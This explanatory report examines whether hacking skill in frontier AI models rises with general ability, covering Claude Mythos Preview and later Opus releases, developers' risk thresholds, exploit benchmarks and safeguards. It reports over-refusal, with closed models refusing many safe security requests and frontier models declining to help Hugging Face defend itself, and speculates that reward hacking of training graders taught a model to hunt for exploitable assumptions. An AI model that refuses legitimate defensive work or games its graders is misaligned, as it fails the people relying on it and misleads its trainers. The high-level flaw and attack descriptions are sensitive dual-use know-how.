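# Stronger Reasoning and Added Security Risk in Frontier Model Releases

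## General ability, dangerous skills and uplift

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build most of them. Each new model tends to reason better, write better software and work longer without help than the last. Some of these abilities could also help someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon, so developers test for those dangers before a release. If general ability can improve without dangerous skills improving as much, a company could sell a much better model without giving attackers much new help.

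Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. Its *System Card* (2026), the document of test results that accompanies the release, describes the model as substantially stronger than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, "across the board". Anthropic did not train Opus 5 specifically for hacking, but it hacks better than Opus 4.8, and Anthropic thinks the general improvement is the likely cause. Yet Opus 5 remains far behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at turning software flaws into working attacks, although the two are comparable on many tests of other work. Hacking skill therefore rose without anyone aiming at it, but less than it might have, so the same results can be used to argue that the release is dangerous or that it is safe.

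### Ability, refusal and uplift

General capability is how well a model does across many kinds of task. Testers usually summarise it in one index built from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. A dangerous capability is skill at a specific task that could cause serious harm, such as writing code that takes over a server or helping to make a pathogen. The index can rise because a model got better at spreadsheets and contract law but not at virology. The index can also barely change while a dangerous skill improves sharply, if the developer trains for that skill.

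Safeguards are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and access rules that limit what users can get from a model, but they do not change what the model is able to do. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on security tasks based on 430 known software vulnerabilities. It recorded whether each model complied and, for a subset of tasks that could be checked automatically, whether its answer worked. Five of the seven closed-weight models, which run only on their developers' servers, refused every request that the researchers classed as risky. The three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, rarely refused, and they succeeded on 59 to 64 per cent of the risky requests.

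Those refusals don't show whether the five closed models could have done the work. To find out, a tester needs a version with the safeguards off. Anthropic has such a "helpful-only" version during training, but the scores in the system card come from the finished model with safeguards in place, unless otherwise specified. A low score on a dangerous task can therefore mean that the model was unable or unwilling to do it, and a reader has to check which version the testers ran.

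Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with the model than without it. Suppose a professional intruder needs an afternoon to write a piece of attack code that a student could not write in a year. A model that produces the code in ten minutes saves the professional an afternoon, but it gives the student code they could not have written themselves. A benchmark score alone cannot establish uplift, because the same model capability gives these two people very different amounts of it.

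Now suppose that a free model published last year already gives the student the same code. The student's uplift compared with having no AI is unchanged, but the marginal risk of the new release, meaning the risk it adds to what attackers could already do with other available models and tools, is close to zero. The measured risk therefore depends on the baseline. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, compares help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, a baseline that stays fixed as models improve. If the baseline is instead updated with each new model, ten successive releases can each add very little to the one before and together still give a novice substantial uplift.

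### From a flaw to a break-in

An attack on software typically starts with vulnerability discovery, which means finding a mistake in a program that an outsider could abuse. The next step is exploit development, which means writing code that uses the mistake to take control of a system. The attacker then moves from that system to others on the network.

Saebo and colleagues illustrate the early part of this path with a 2016 flaw in PHP, a language that many websites run on. The analysis is an explanation of how one PHP function handles errors badly and can write data outside the memory set aside for it. The proof of concept is a small input that makes PHP crash under a memory-checking tool, which shows that the flaw is real and reachable. The exploit goes further and gives an outsider a remote shell, which lets them type commands on someone else's server.

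A shell on one server is seldom the attacker's final goal. The attacker usually goes on to look for stored passwords, gain administrator rights and move from machine to machine until they reach something valuable. This work depends less on knowing how a program lays out its memory than on patience, planning and keeping track of an unfamiliar environment. Because those skills are general, a model that improves at long office tasks could plausibly improve here too, even if it gets no better at writing exploits.

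Finding flaws helps defenders because they can't repair a flaw until someone finds it, and a repair, once installed, stops attackers from exploiting it. Anthropic reports the flaws its models find to the people who maintain the software and gives them time to fix the problem before it publishes the details. Help Net Security reported in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) that the company will allow 30 days for serious flaws instead of 90, starting with reports sent in January 2027, because other models are increasingly likely to find the same bugs. Defenders therefore need to patch a flaw before attackers find and exploit it. Anthropic expects some fixes to take longer than the new deadline, for example in critical infrastructure, so early discovery helps defenders of those systems less.

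OpenAI makes a similar case for broad access. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company judges its models better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, and concedes that the resulting advantage for defenders may narrow as offensive skill improves.

The line between discovering a flaw and exploiting it is blurred for proofs of concept. Saebo and colleagues had three security experts rate each proof of concept from 1 (it only shows that the flaw is reachable) to 4 (it achieves the break-in or needs a trivial change to do so), and treated levels 3 and 4 as risky. Pairs of experts gave the same rating about half the time and agreed on whether a proof of concept was risky in 82 per cent of comparisons. That is decent agreement for a fuzzy question, but a filter that has to make the same judgement millions of times a day will get many cases wrong.

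The researchers then checked whether the ratings were meaningful, in a test that also gives a small measurement of uplift for AI attackers. They asked two AI agents, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro, to write working exploits with and without a ready-made proof of concept. On the 27 tasks at level 4, the proof of concept raised DeepSeek's successes from 15 to 26 and MiMo's from 21 to 26. DeepSeek gained more than twice as much because MiMo could already do most of the tasks alone. On the 24 tasks at level 3, MiMo gained more, going from 11 to 18 while DeepSeek went from 14 to 17. These are small samples. Both agents also needed far less computation when they had the proof of concept, which a count of successes doesn't measure.

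Developers still have to decide which uses to allow. For Opus 5, Anthropic lets every user search source code for flaws but blocks the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies ship programs. This rule favours defenders because a program's maker has the source, while an outsider often has only the binary. But attackers can also use the permitted search when the source is public, as it is for much of the software that runs the internet.

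### What "proportional" could mean

People who worry about a release, or defend one, often ask whether dangerous skill grew in proportion to general ability. That question is harder to answer than it sounds, as an example with invented numbers shows. The example compares an older model, a newer one, and a third that scores highest on both of two tests.

| Invented test | Older model | Newer model | Strongest model | Newer model's gain over older | Share of gap closed |
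|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General index | 50 | 66 | 70 | +32% | 80% |
| Same index, doubled, plus 100 | 200 | 232 | 240 | +16% | 80% |
| Exploit test, 100 tasks | 10% | 20% | 60% | +100% | 20% |
| Same exploit test with 100 easy tasks added | 55% | 60% | 80% | +9% | 20% |

On the original tests, exploit skill doubled while general ability rose by about a third, so exploit skill seems to have grown three times as fast. When the testers add a hundred exploit tasks so easy that all three models solve every one, the gain in exploit skill drops from 100 per cent to 9 and seems to lag far behind the gain in general ability, even though the models haven't changed. A percentage gain depends on where the scale's zero is set, and neither an index of general ability nor a collection of exploit tasks has a natural zero.

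The last column shows how much of the gap between the older model and the strongest one the newer model closed.

share of gap closed = (newer − older) ÷ (strongest − older)

If every score *s* becomes *a* × *s* + *b*, the *b* disappears in both subtractions and the *a* cancels in the division, so the share is unaffected by the changes that distorted the percentages. The newer model in the table closed four fifths of the gap to the strongest model in general ability and one fifth in exploit writing, so one could reasonably argue that the two diverged.

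The measure has its own limits. Stretching or shifting the score scale does not change the share, but a conversion that treats hard and easy tasks differently does. Converting the invented exploit scores to log-odds, a common scale for success rates, raises the share from 20 to 31 per cent. The measure also becomes unstable when the two reference models have similar scores. If the older model scores 50 and the strongest scores 52, one point of noise shifts the result by half the gap. The share also depends on which reference models are chosen.

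Most importantly, dangerous skills can make up a small share of a model's improvement and still pose too great a risk. A model that takes over 10 of 100 well-defended systems may already be intolerable, even if its general ability grew faster.

### The developers' thresholds

Developers set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which their own policies require stronger protection. Anthropic describes the commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy as if-then commitments, meaning that if a model exceeds a certain level, stricter safeguards must follow. It calls its levels for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI uses two levels. In its plain-language version, High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of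 billions of dollars in damage.

| Level | Chemical and biological weapons | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws |
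| OpenAI, Critical | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or, connected to equipment, completes the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention | The model finds and exploits previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
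| Anthropic, CB-1 | The model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, non-novel weapons with potential for catastrophic damage | Outside the CB levels |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | The model can stand in for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to novel weapons with catastrophic potential | Outside the CB levels |

OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025. On 7 August 2026, the company repeated the Critical definition for hacking in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and announced that it could not rule out that level for a coming model, Astra. On 18 August, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. Anthropic's CB-2 wording dates from May 2026, when the company rewrote its threshold for novel weapons.

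Google DeepMind has a comparable scheme in its Frontier Safety Framework. The September 2025 version calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and those for misuse are explicitly based on uplift. A model reaches the level for hacking, or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, when it helps attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale.

OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 cover roughly the same threat, a person with modest training making a known weapon. At the upper level, OpenAI's Critical depends on whether an expert could develop something new with the model's help, while Anthropic's CB-2 depends on whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of an expert. A model might well be useful to a leading virologist long before it could replace one, so the same model could reach Critical for biology and stay below CB-2.

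These levels are all broad, so saying that a model crossed no new threshold doesn't show that its abilities stayed the same. OpenAI described GPT-5.6 as a meaningful step up in hacking ability and rated it High, a level that covers a wide range of ability. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, became the company's first model at Critical, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* for that release. Developers also don't always know whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic says it is difficult to tell with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and it treats Opus 5 as if it does.

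### Three ways to keep the skills apart

A developer who wants general ability without the dangerous skill can leave the skill out of training, take it out of the model, or keep it and control who can use it.

A developer can leave dangerous skills out of targeted training, as with Opus 5, so that the model gets no deliberate practice at, say, writing exploits. This takes little effort, but it doesn't guarantee that the model won't gain those skills, because improving a program takes nearly the same understanding as breaking it. The phrase "not specifically trained for cyber tasks" is also weaker than it may sound, because Opus 5's training data included public web pages, and the public web has plenty of writing about security.

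A more drastic measure is to remove dangerous knowledge from the model. Developers can filter texts on a dangerous subject out of the training data, or try to make a finished model forget them through further training, which researchers call unlearning. Removal should work best when the danger comes from specialised facts that ordinary users never need, as in parts of virology, and worst when it comes from a skill that both good programmers and intruders use. Even where removal works, a model with a search tool may retrieve the missing information, and someone who has the model's parameters may train it on that information again.

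Restricting access to a dangerous skill does not remove it from the model. OpenAI uses several layers of safeguards for GPT-5.6. It trains the models to refuse unsafe requests, runs classifiers (automatic filters) that can stop an unsafe answer as the model writes it, and searches for suspicious patterns across conversations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that if one layer fails, others can still prevent or limit harm. Vetted users get more access. Axios, in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), described two tiers of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defenders. Daybreak Blue offers the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level hacking guardrails, and Daybreak Red offers a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for checking exploits and for more advanced research into security flaws.

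To support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous skill, a developer has to test the model with safeguards off and make a serious effort to draw the skill out. If the developer claims instead that attackers cannot get at the skill, it has to test the safeguards, and that claim no longer holds once somebody steals the model or the developer publishes its parameters.

Access rules also hinder defenders. In experiments by Saebo and colleagues, the five models that refused every risky request also refused between 28 and 62 per cent of the safe ones. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had the same problem in July 2026, after OpenAI agents broke into its systems during a security test. When it asked frontier models for help with the defence, they refused, so it used open-weight models instead.

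## Claude Mythos Preview: does hacking skill rise with general ability?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not make the model generally available. Its strongest model until then had been Claude Opus 4.6. The company's security testers spent about a month using the new model to look for software flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser when a user asked it to.

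One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Computers that exchange data over the internet report to each other which pieces have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. It didn't check where a reported piece began. If an attacker sent a starting number about two billion places away from the real one, a subtraction overflowed, and the program treated the number as both below one limit and above another. It then deleted the only entry in the list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed. The search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 in total, and also produced several dozen other findings. Spotting this flaw took close reading and some arithmetic, which programmers also use to fix bugs.

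Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked the model in the evening to find a way to take over a remote machine, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. This suggests that the model helps non-experts write exploits, but it is an anecdote, with no count of failed attempts and no comparison group.

### Where the skill came from, and why Anthropic limited access

Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the model's hacking skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and add that the same improvements made it better at repairing flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the programme for partner access, gives the same explanation.

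The word "explicitly" doesn't rule out security material in the training data, as with Opus 5, or coding exercises that happened to teach hacking. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news summary, reports that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks, a stronger claim than the company made. Anthropic also came up with its explanation after the fact. To test it, the company would have to train the model twice, with and without the suspected ingredients, and it has published no such experiment.

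Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview largely because of the model's hacking skill. It wrote in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. According to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, the main worry was exploits, because the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then combine them into a complete one. Anthropic gave access to large technology companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix their systems before comparable models became common. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected such models to become common within six to twelve months.

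Anthropic gave the partners the model with few filters. It monitors their use but doesn't block requests that its classifiers flag, because trusted defenders may need to write exploits. The restriction is therefore on who gets the model, and Anthropic said it would develop stronger filters before offering models of this class widely.

### Gains over Opus 4.6

If hacking skill rises with general ability, both should have risen between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The system card reports that the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs, rose from 80.8 to 93.9 per cent. The repairs come from public code, so a model might have seen some of the answers in training. Anthropic removed the problems that any of the compared models seemed to have memorised, and at its chosen cut-off Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points.

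For hacking, the card reports results on CyberGym, in which the model must trigger 1,507 past flaws in open-source programs from their descriptions. The score rose from 67 to 83 per cent. Exploiting a flaw is harder than triggering it, and when Anthropic released the model, no public test of exploit writing was hard enough to measure its ability. ExploitGym, which university researchers developed with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, filled part of that gap in May. For each of 898 repaired flaws, the model has two hours to use the flaw to run code that the target should forbid. Cheng and colleagues report 157 successes for Mythos Preview and 15 for Opus 4.6.

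Changes in percentages are hard to compare when some start near zero and others near 100, so the last column of the table gives the change in the odds, which are the success rate divided by the failure rate. If a model goes from solving 80 tasks in 100 to solving 90, its odds rise from 4 to 9.

| Test | Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair real software | 80.8% | 93.9% | 3.7 |
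| SWE-bench Pro | Harder repairs across several files | 53.4% | 77.8% | 3.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Carry out work at a command line | 65.4% | 82% | 2.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Answer expert-level questions | 40.0% | 56.8% | 2.0 |
| USA Mathematical Olympiad 2026 | Write proofs | 42.3% | 97.6% | 55 |
| CyberGym | Trigger a described flaw | 67% | 83% | 2.4 |
| ExploitGym | Turn a described flaw into an exploit | 1.7% | 17.5% | 12 |

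Triggering known flaws improved about as much as ordinary software work, while exploit writing, in the last row, improved several times more. But the largest jump by far was in olympiad proofs, a skill that no one restricts, so the jump in exploit writing alone doesn't show that something special happened to hacking. Large, uneven jumps between two models seem to be normal, and some reflect a weakness in the older model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, for instance, had already scored 95.2 per cent on the same olympiad.

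A note in the system card of the next Opus model later revised the Opus 4.6 score in the CyberGym row to 74 per cent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses the revised score in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), its review of the public evidence on Mythos Preview's hacking. With that baseline, the odds rise by a factor of 1.7, less than for either set of software repairs. Epoch AI also suspects that the benchmark is essentially saturated, meaning that the best models score about as high as its faulty tasks allow.

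### The Firefox exploits

In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits for the Firefox browser, against 2 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic had earlier used Opus 4.6 to find flaws in Firefox 147, which Mozilla fixed in the next version. Opus 4.6 turned those flaws into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then made the exercise into a formal test of 250 trials, five from each of 50 categories of crashes. To pass, the model had to read a secret and copy it to another directory, which required running code of its own choosing. Mythos Preview passed 181 trials and got partial control in 29 more.

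The 181 successes were against Firefox's JavaScript engine in a container, without the sandbox and other defences of a real browser. To attack the browser as people use it, an attacker would also need to escape the sandbox. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview did so in another case, with a browser exploit that chained four flaws.

Nor are they 181 different exploits. Almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs, whichever crash it had started from. Anthropic repeated the test without them, and *Section 3*, a summary that gives the percentages from the system card's charts, lists the results:

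| Model | All bugs: full or partial control | Full control only | Without the top two bugs: full or partial control | Full control only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 84.0% | 72.4% | 85.2% | 4.4% |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | not given | 7.6% | not given |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4.4% | not given | 12.0% | not given |

Full control fell from 72.4 to 4.4 per cent, but partial control rose by about as much, so the total barely changed. The model could still crash the engine in a controlled way nearly every time, but it could rarely go on to run its own code. Counted by distinct bugs, Mythos Preview fully exploited four and Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably. That is still a clear lead, but a much smaller one than 181 against 2.

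The result is still informative, because a real attacker also looks for the easiest bug and needs only one working exploit. Repeatedly picking the two best candidates out of 50 categories also takes skill. Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model than Opus, seems to have recognised the same two bugs but failed to exploit them, which would explain why it did better once they were removed. The Firefox test is good evidence that Mythos Preview reliably exploits a favourable bug, but much weaker evidence about how well it exploits an ordinary one.

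The newer benchmarks make it harder to score well by repeatedly exploiting a few easy bugs. ExploitGym counts an exploit only if it uses the assigned flaw. When Cheng and colleagues also counted exploits that used other flaws, the totals rose to 226 for Mythos Preview and 36 for Opus 4.6. Both models therefore do sometimes take easier routes, but Mythos Preview's lead doesn't depend on them. ExploitBench separately scores each of 41 flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, with the engine's own sandbox switched on. Mythos Preview reached full control on 21 of them. No other model did so on any flaw in the same set-up, though one succeeded on two with specially built software around it.

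### Finding flaws and running whole attacks

Mythos Preview's lead looks smaller in the stages of an attack that come before and after exploit writing.

Epoch AI found it unclear how much better Mythos Preview is at discovering flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered partners up to $100 million in usage credits, and many more people searching would find more flaws even with an older model. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and their lead saw no evidence that it searched better than the earlier tools. In general, though, the model seems to raise fewer false alarms, probably because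 it can write an exploit to check whether a suspected flaw is real.

The best evidence on whether models can carry an attack through to the end comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. It built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, from first reconnaissance to full control, and estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. According to a summary of its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the older Opus 4.6 completed 16, or half.

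External testers, whom the system card doesn't name, found limits too. The model failed to complete a simulated industrial control network and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The networks it took over had no active defenders. The testers still called their results a lower bound, because performance was improving when the computing budget ran out.

### A single factor behind many benchmarks

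A comparison of two models isn't enough to show whether hacking skill rises with general ability. Epoch AI has compared many models on many tests using principal component analysis, a standard statistical method.

The method starts from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. It finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models, which is called the first component. If all the weights are positive, a model that ranks high on this component tends to do well on everything, so it makes sense to call it general ability. The method then removes the variation that the first component accounts for and finds the next component in what remains.

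In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures about half the variance in scores between models. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar. The other half of the variance reflects narrower skills, traits of particular model families ("Claudiness" refers to Anthropic's models), and measurement error.

A second calculation gives a similar result. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is typically about 46 per cent for benchmarks in different categories.

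If hacking behaves like a typical test category, general ability accounts for roughly half of the differences in hacking scores between models. That assumption may not hold, because these figures are averages over many kinds of test, and hacking could follow the general factor more or less closely than average. The other half of the differences reflects both specific hacking skill and noise.

Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long period will correlate more strongly, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. In a primary school, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Similarly, newer models have had more computing power, more data and more practice of every sort, including hacking. A high correlation shows that developers have so far improved hacking skill and general ability together, but not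 whether they could improve one without the other.

### Index points and hours of hacking

Epoch AI also publishes a running measure of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It rests on a simple curve that links a model's ability to its expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a* × (*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark, and *a* sets how quickly scores rise as ability approaches difficulty. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50 per cent. A computer picks the values that best fit all the scores, which works even when most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks.

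Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, called Mythos Preview near trend on this index. But on Anthropic's own version, which relies mostly on internal benchmarks, the company's progress up to Mythos Preview was 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the comparison starts. The error bars are wide because few benchmarks are hard enough to place such a strong model precisely. Whether the general gain was ordinary is therefore open to dispute.

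AISI measures hacking ability by time horizon, the length of the longest tasks, timed by human experts, that a model can complete at a set success rate. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives that rate as 80 per cent, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months, but by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. At the newer rate, the horizon grows nearly sixfold in a year instead of nearly threefold. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, though the institute couldn't tell whether this was the start of a faster trend.

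General ability is measured in index points and hacking skill in hours, which are different kinds of quantity. These findings therefore don't establish that hacking pulled ahead while general ability stayed on trend. Hours are a real unit, though AISI calls its set of tasks narrow. The size of an index point depends on the modelling assumptions. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains this by comparison with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in ability as the step from 115 to 130.

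An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose the index rises 12 points a year and the hacking horizon doubles every six months, so each doubling corresponds to six points. If that relationship holds, a new model three points above the index trend will have a hacking horizon about 41 per cent above its own trend. The same advance can easily be lost in the error bars on the index chart yet look like a break from the trend on the hacking chart.

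One way around the problem is to convert each measure into months ahead of its own trend. Epoch AI did this for hacking by combining about fifteen security benchmarks, most of them about exploits, into a separate index. It placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend and GPT-5.5 about three. The 90 per cent intervals are 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5, so the gap between the two models is uncertain. A fair comparison would need the same calculation for general ability, over the same period and with the same models.

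Some of the public disagreement over whether GPT-5.5 had caught up with Mythos Preview arose because testers had used two versions of Mythos, an early checkpoint and the stronger one that partners received in April. GPT-5.5 was close to the early checkpoint but well behind the April version.

### The argument that the skills can't be separated

Many people drew a general lesson from the release: a developer who wants a better programmer will get a better hacker, like it or not. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* attributes a similar view to AISI, which sees attack skill emerging more and more as a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming. Written out, the argument goes roughly like this:

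1. Writing an exploit consists of understanding code, reasoning about how its parts interact, writing more code, and persisting when an attempt fails.
2. Each of these is a general skill that ordinary software work needs too.
3. A model that gets better at the parts gets better at the whole.
4. Therefore general gains raise exploit skill, even if no one trains for it.

The first premise has good support from Carlini and colleagues, who do this work and call exploit writing a mostly mechanical process of chaining together techniques that experts already understand. In one Linux exploit, the model prepared a block of data that one part of the system read as a network queue and another part read as an administrator's credentials. The trick is ingenious, but it comes from knowing how a program lays out its data and tracking many constraints at once. The second premise is hard to deny for the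 skills on the list, but the list may be incomplete.

Opus 4.6 is a problem for the third premise because it was already a strong programmer, scoring 80.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, yet its success rate at writing exploits without help was close to zero. The two skills looked quite separate in that model. A defender of the argument can reply that a steady improvement in general reliability can look like a sudden leap in hacking. Suppose an exploit takes 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time succeeds in about 1 per cent of attempts (0.8 to the power of 20 is 0.012), while one that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time succeeds in 36 per cent. Real attacks are less simple, because a model can retry a failed step, but the pattern fits the change from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview rather well.

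The same arithmetic shows how general ability could rise without hacking skill rising much. If 19 steps each succeed 98 per cent of the time, and one that needs special expertise succeeds 10 per cent of the time, the whole chain succeeds in about 7 per cent of attempts. General progress on the other 19 steps can never lift that above 10 per cent. The Firefox test without the two best bugs looks like an example, since the model gained partial control in most trials but full control in very few. So premise 3 holds only if no step depends on something that general training doesn't supply.

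### Practice, specialist knowledge and size

One possible missing factor is practice. The commentary *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter* suggests that Mythos Preview got plenty of it by accident. Developers train coding models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grading program rewards success. If the grader has a loophole, the model earns the reward by exploiting it, and so learns to look for assumptions it can break. Anthropic saw some of this behaviour in training, but it is conjecture that this taught the model to hack. If it did, training tasks with fewer loopholes might produce a model that programs equally well but is worse at hacking.

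Specialist knowledge is another possible explanation for the model's hacking skill. Carlini and colleagues list an encyclopaedic knowledge of earlier bugs among its strengths. When they asked it to exploit a set of known Linux flaws, it referred in a few cases to published walkthroughs, so they put more weight on previously unknown flaws, where it can't have seen the answer. Even then it relied on attack techniques that experts have written about for years. A model with the same reasoning ability but no knowledge of those techniques would have to invent them first.

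Model size is another possible explanation. Larger models, which have more internal parameters, tend to be better at nearly everything. Anthropic's general description of how it trained Mythos Preview gives no parameter count. If Mythos Preview is much larger than Opus 4.6, its size could have improved both coding and hacking, and a developer could in principle hold back its largest models and sell smaller ones. Comparing the two models can't separate the effect of size from the effects of better training methods or accidental practice, because all three may have changed at once.

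The argument's conclusion therefore holds in a modest form. General gains do raise hacking skill, and after Mythos Preview it would be reckless to assume that a model can't hack because its developer never taught it to. Supporting the stronger claim, that hacking skill must rise in step with everything else, would require comparing models of similar general ability that had different amounts of security practice. Anthropic's later Opus models come closer to allowing that comparison.

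## Claude Opus 4.7 to 5.5: leaving cyber training out

Between April and September 2026, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5. All four were generally available, unlike Mythos Preview. To limit the models' hacking skill, Anthropic said it tried to reduce the skill while training Opus 4.7 and left deliberate training on security tasks out of Opus 5. Only the first approach can push the skill below the level that general training would produce.

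### Opus 4.7: an attempt at reduction

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, nine days after it announced Mythos Preview, partly to try out new cyber filters on a weaker model. The release announcement mentioned in passing that Anthropic had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's hacking skills during training, which means lowering them while other skills stay the same or keep improving. In *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, Bathgate reports that Anthropic claimed to have used new techniques to reduce the skills. Anthropic's wording is weaker, because a company can experiment with a method and find that it doesn't work.

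Anthropic hasn't disclosed how it tried to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber skills. It might have filtered security texts out of the training data, trained the model to forget them, or stopped rewarding it for writing exploits. It also hasn't published scores for a version of Opus 4.7 without the reduction, and only a comparison with that version could show how much skill the method removed. The best available substitute is to compare Opus 4.7 with the Opus models before and after it.

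On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger known flaws, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1 per cent. Opus 4.6 had scored about 74 per cent on Anthropic's revised figure, so this skill did not improve, though coding did. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi's commentary on the model's system card, takes a similar view of the overall results, placing Opus 4.7 ahead of Opus 4.6 in general ability but about level with it in hacking. This is what a successful reduction in cyber ability would look like. The test still had room for higher scores, since Opus 4.8 scored 78.8 per cent six weeks later.

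On the Firefox test, by contrast, Opus 4.7 gained full or partial control in 35.2 per cent of trials, up from 15.2 per cent for Opus 4.6. Scores on this test vary between runs (Sonnet 4.6 went from 4.4 to 8.8 per cent when Anthropic repeated it), but the skill probably rose. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it would have risen further without the reduction.

AISI also tested Opus 4.7, which had an average pass rate of 48.6 per cent on expert-level security tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a competing general model, scored slightly higher at 52.4 per cent, and Mythos Preview scored 68.6 per cent.

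Opus 4.8 followed on 28 May. Anthropic published these results for the two models and Mythos Preview, all with safeguards off:

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: flaw triggered | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| ExploitBench: average steps completed, out of 16 | 3.66 | 5.45 | 9.90 |
| Firefox 147: full or partial control | 35.2% | 68.8% | 86.8% |
| Firefox 147: full control | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |

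Opus 4.8 did better on every line. If the reduction held Opus 4.7 back, either Anthropic dropped it for Opus 4.8 or general progress made up for it within six weeks. If the reduction had little effect, these are ordinary gains from one model to the next. The scores fit both explanations, so Opus 4.7 isn't evidence that reduction works.

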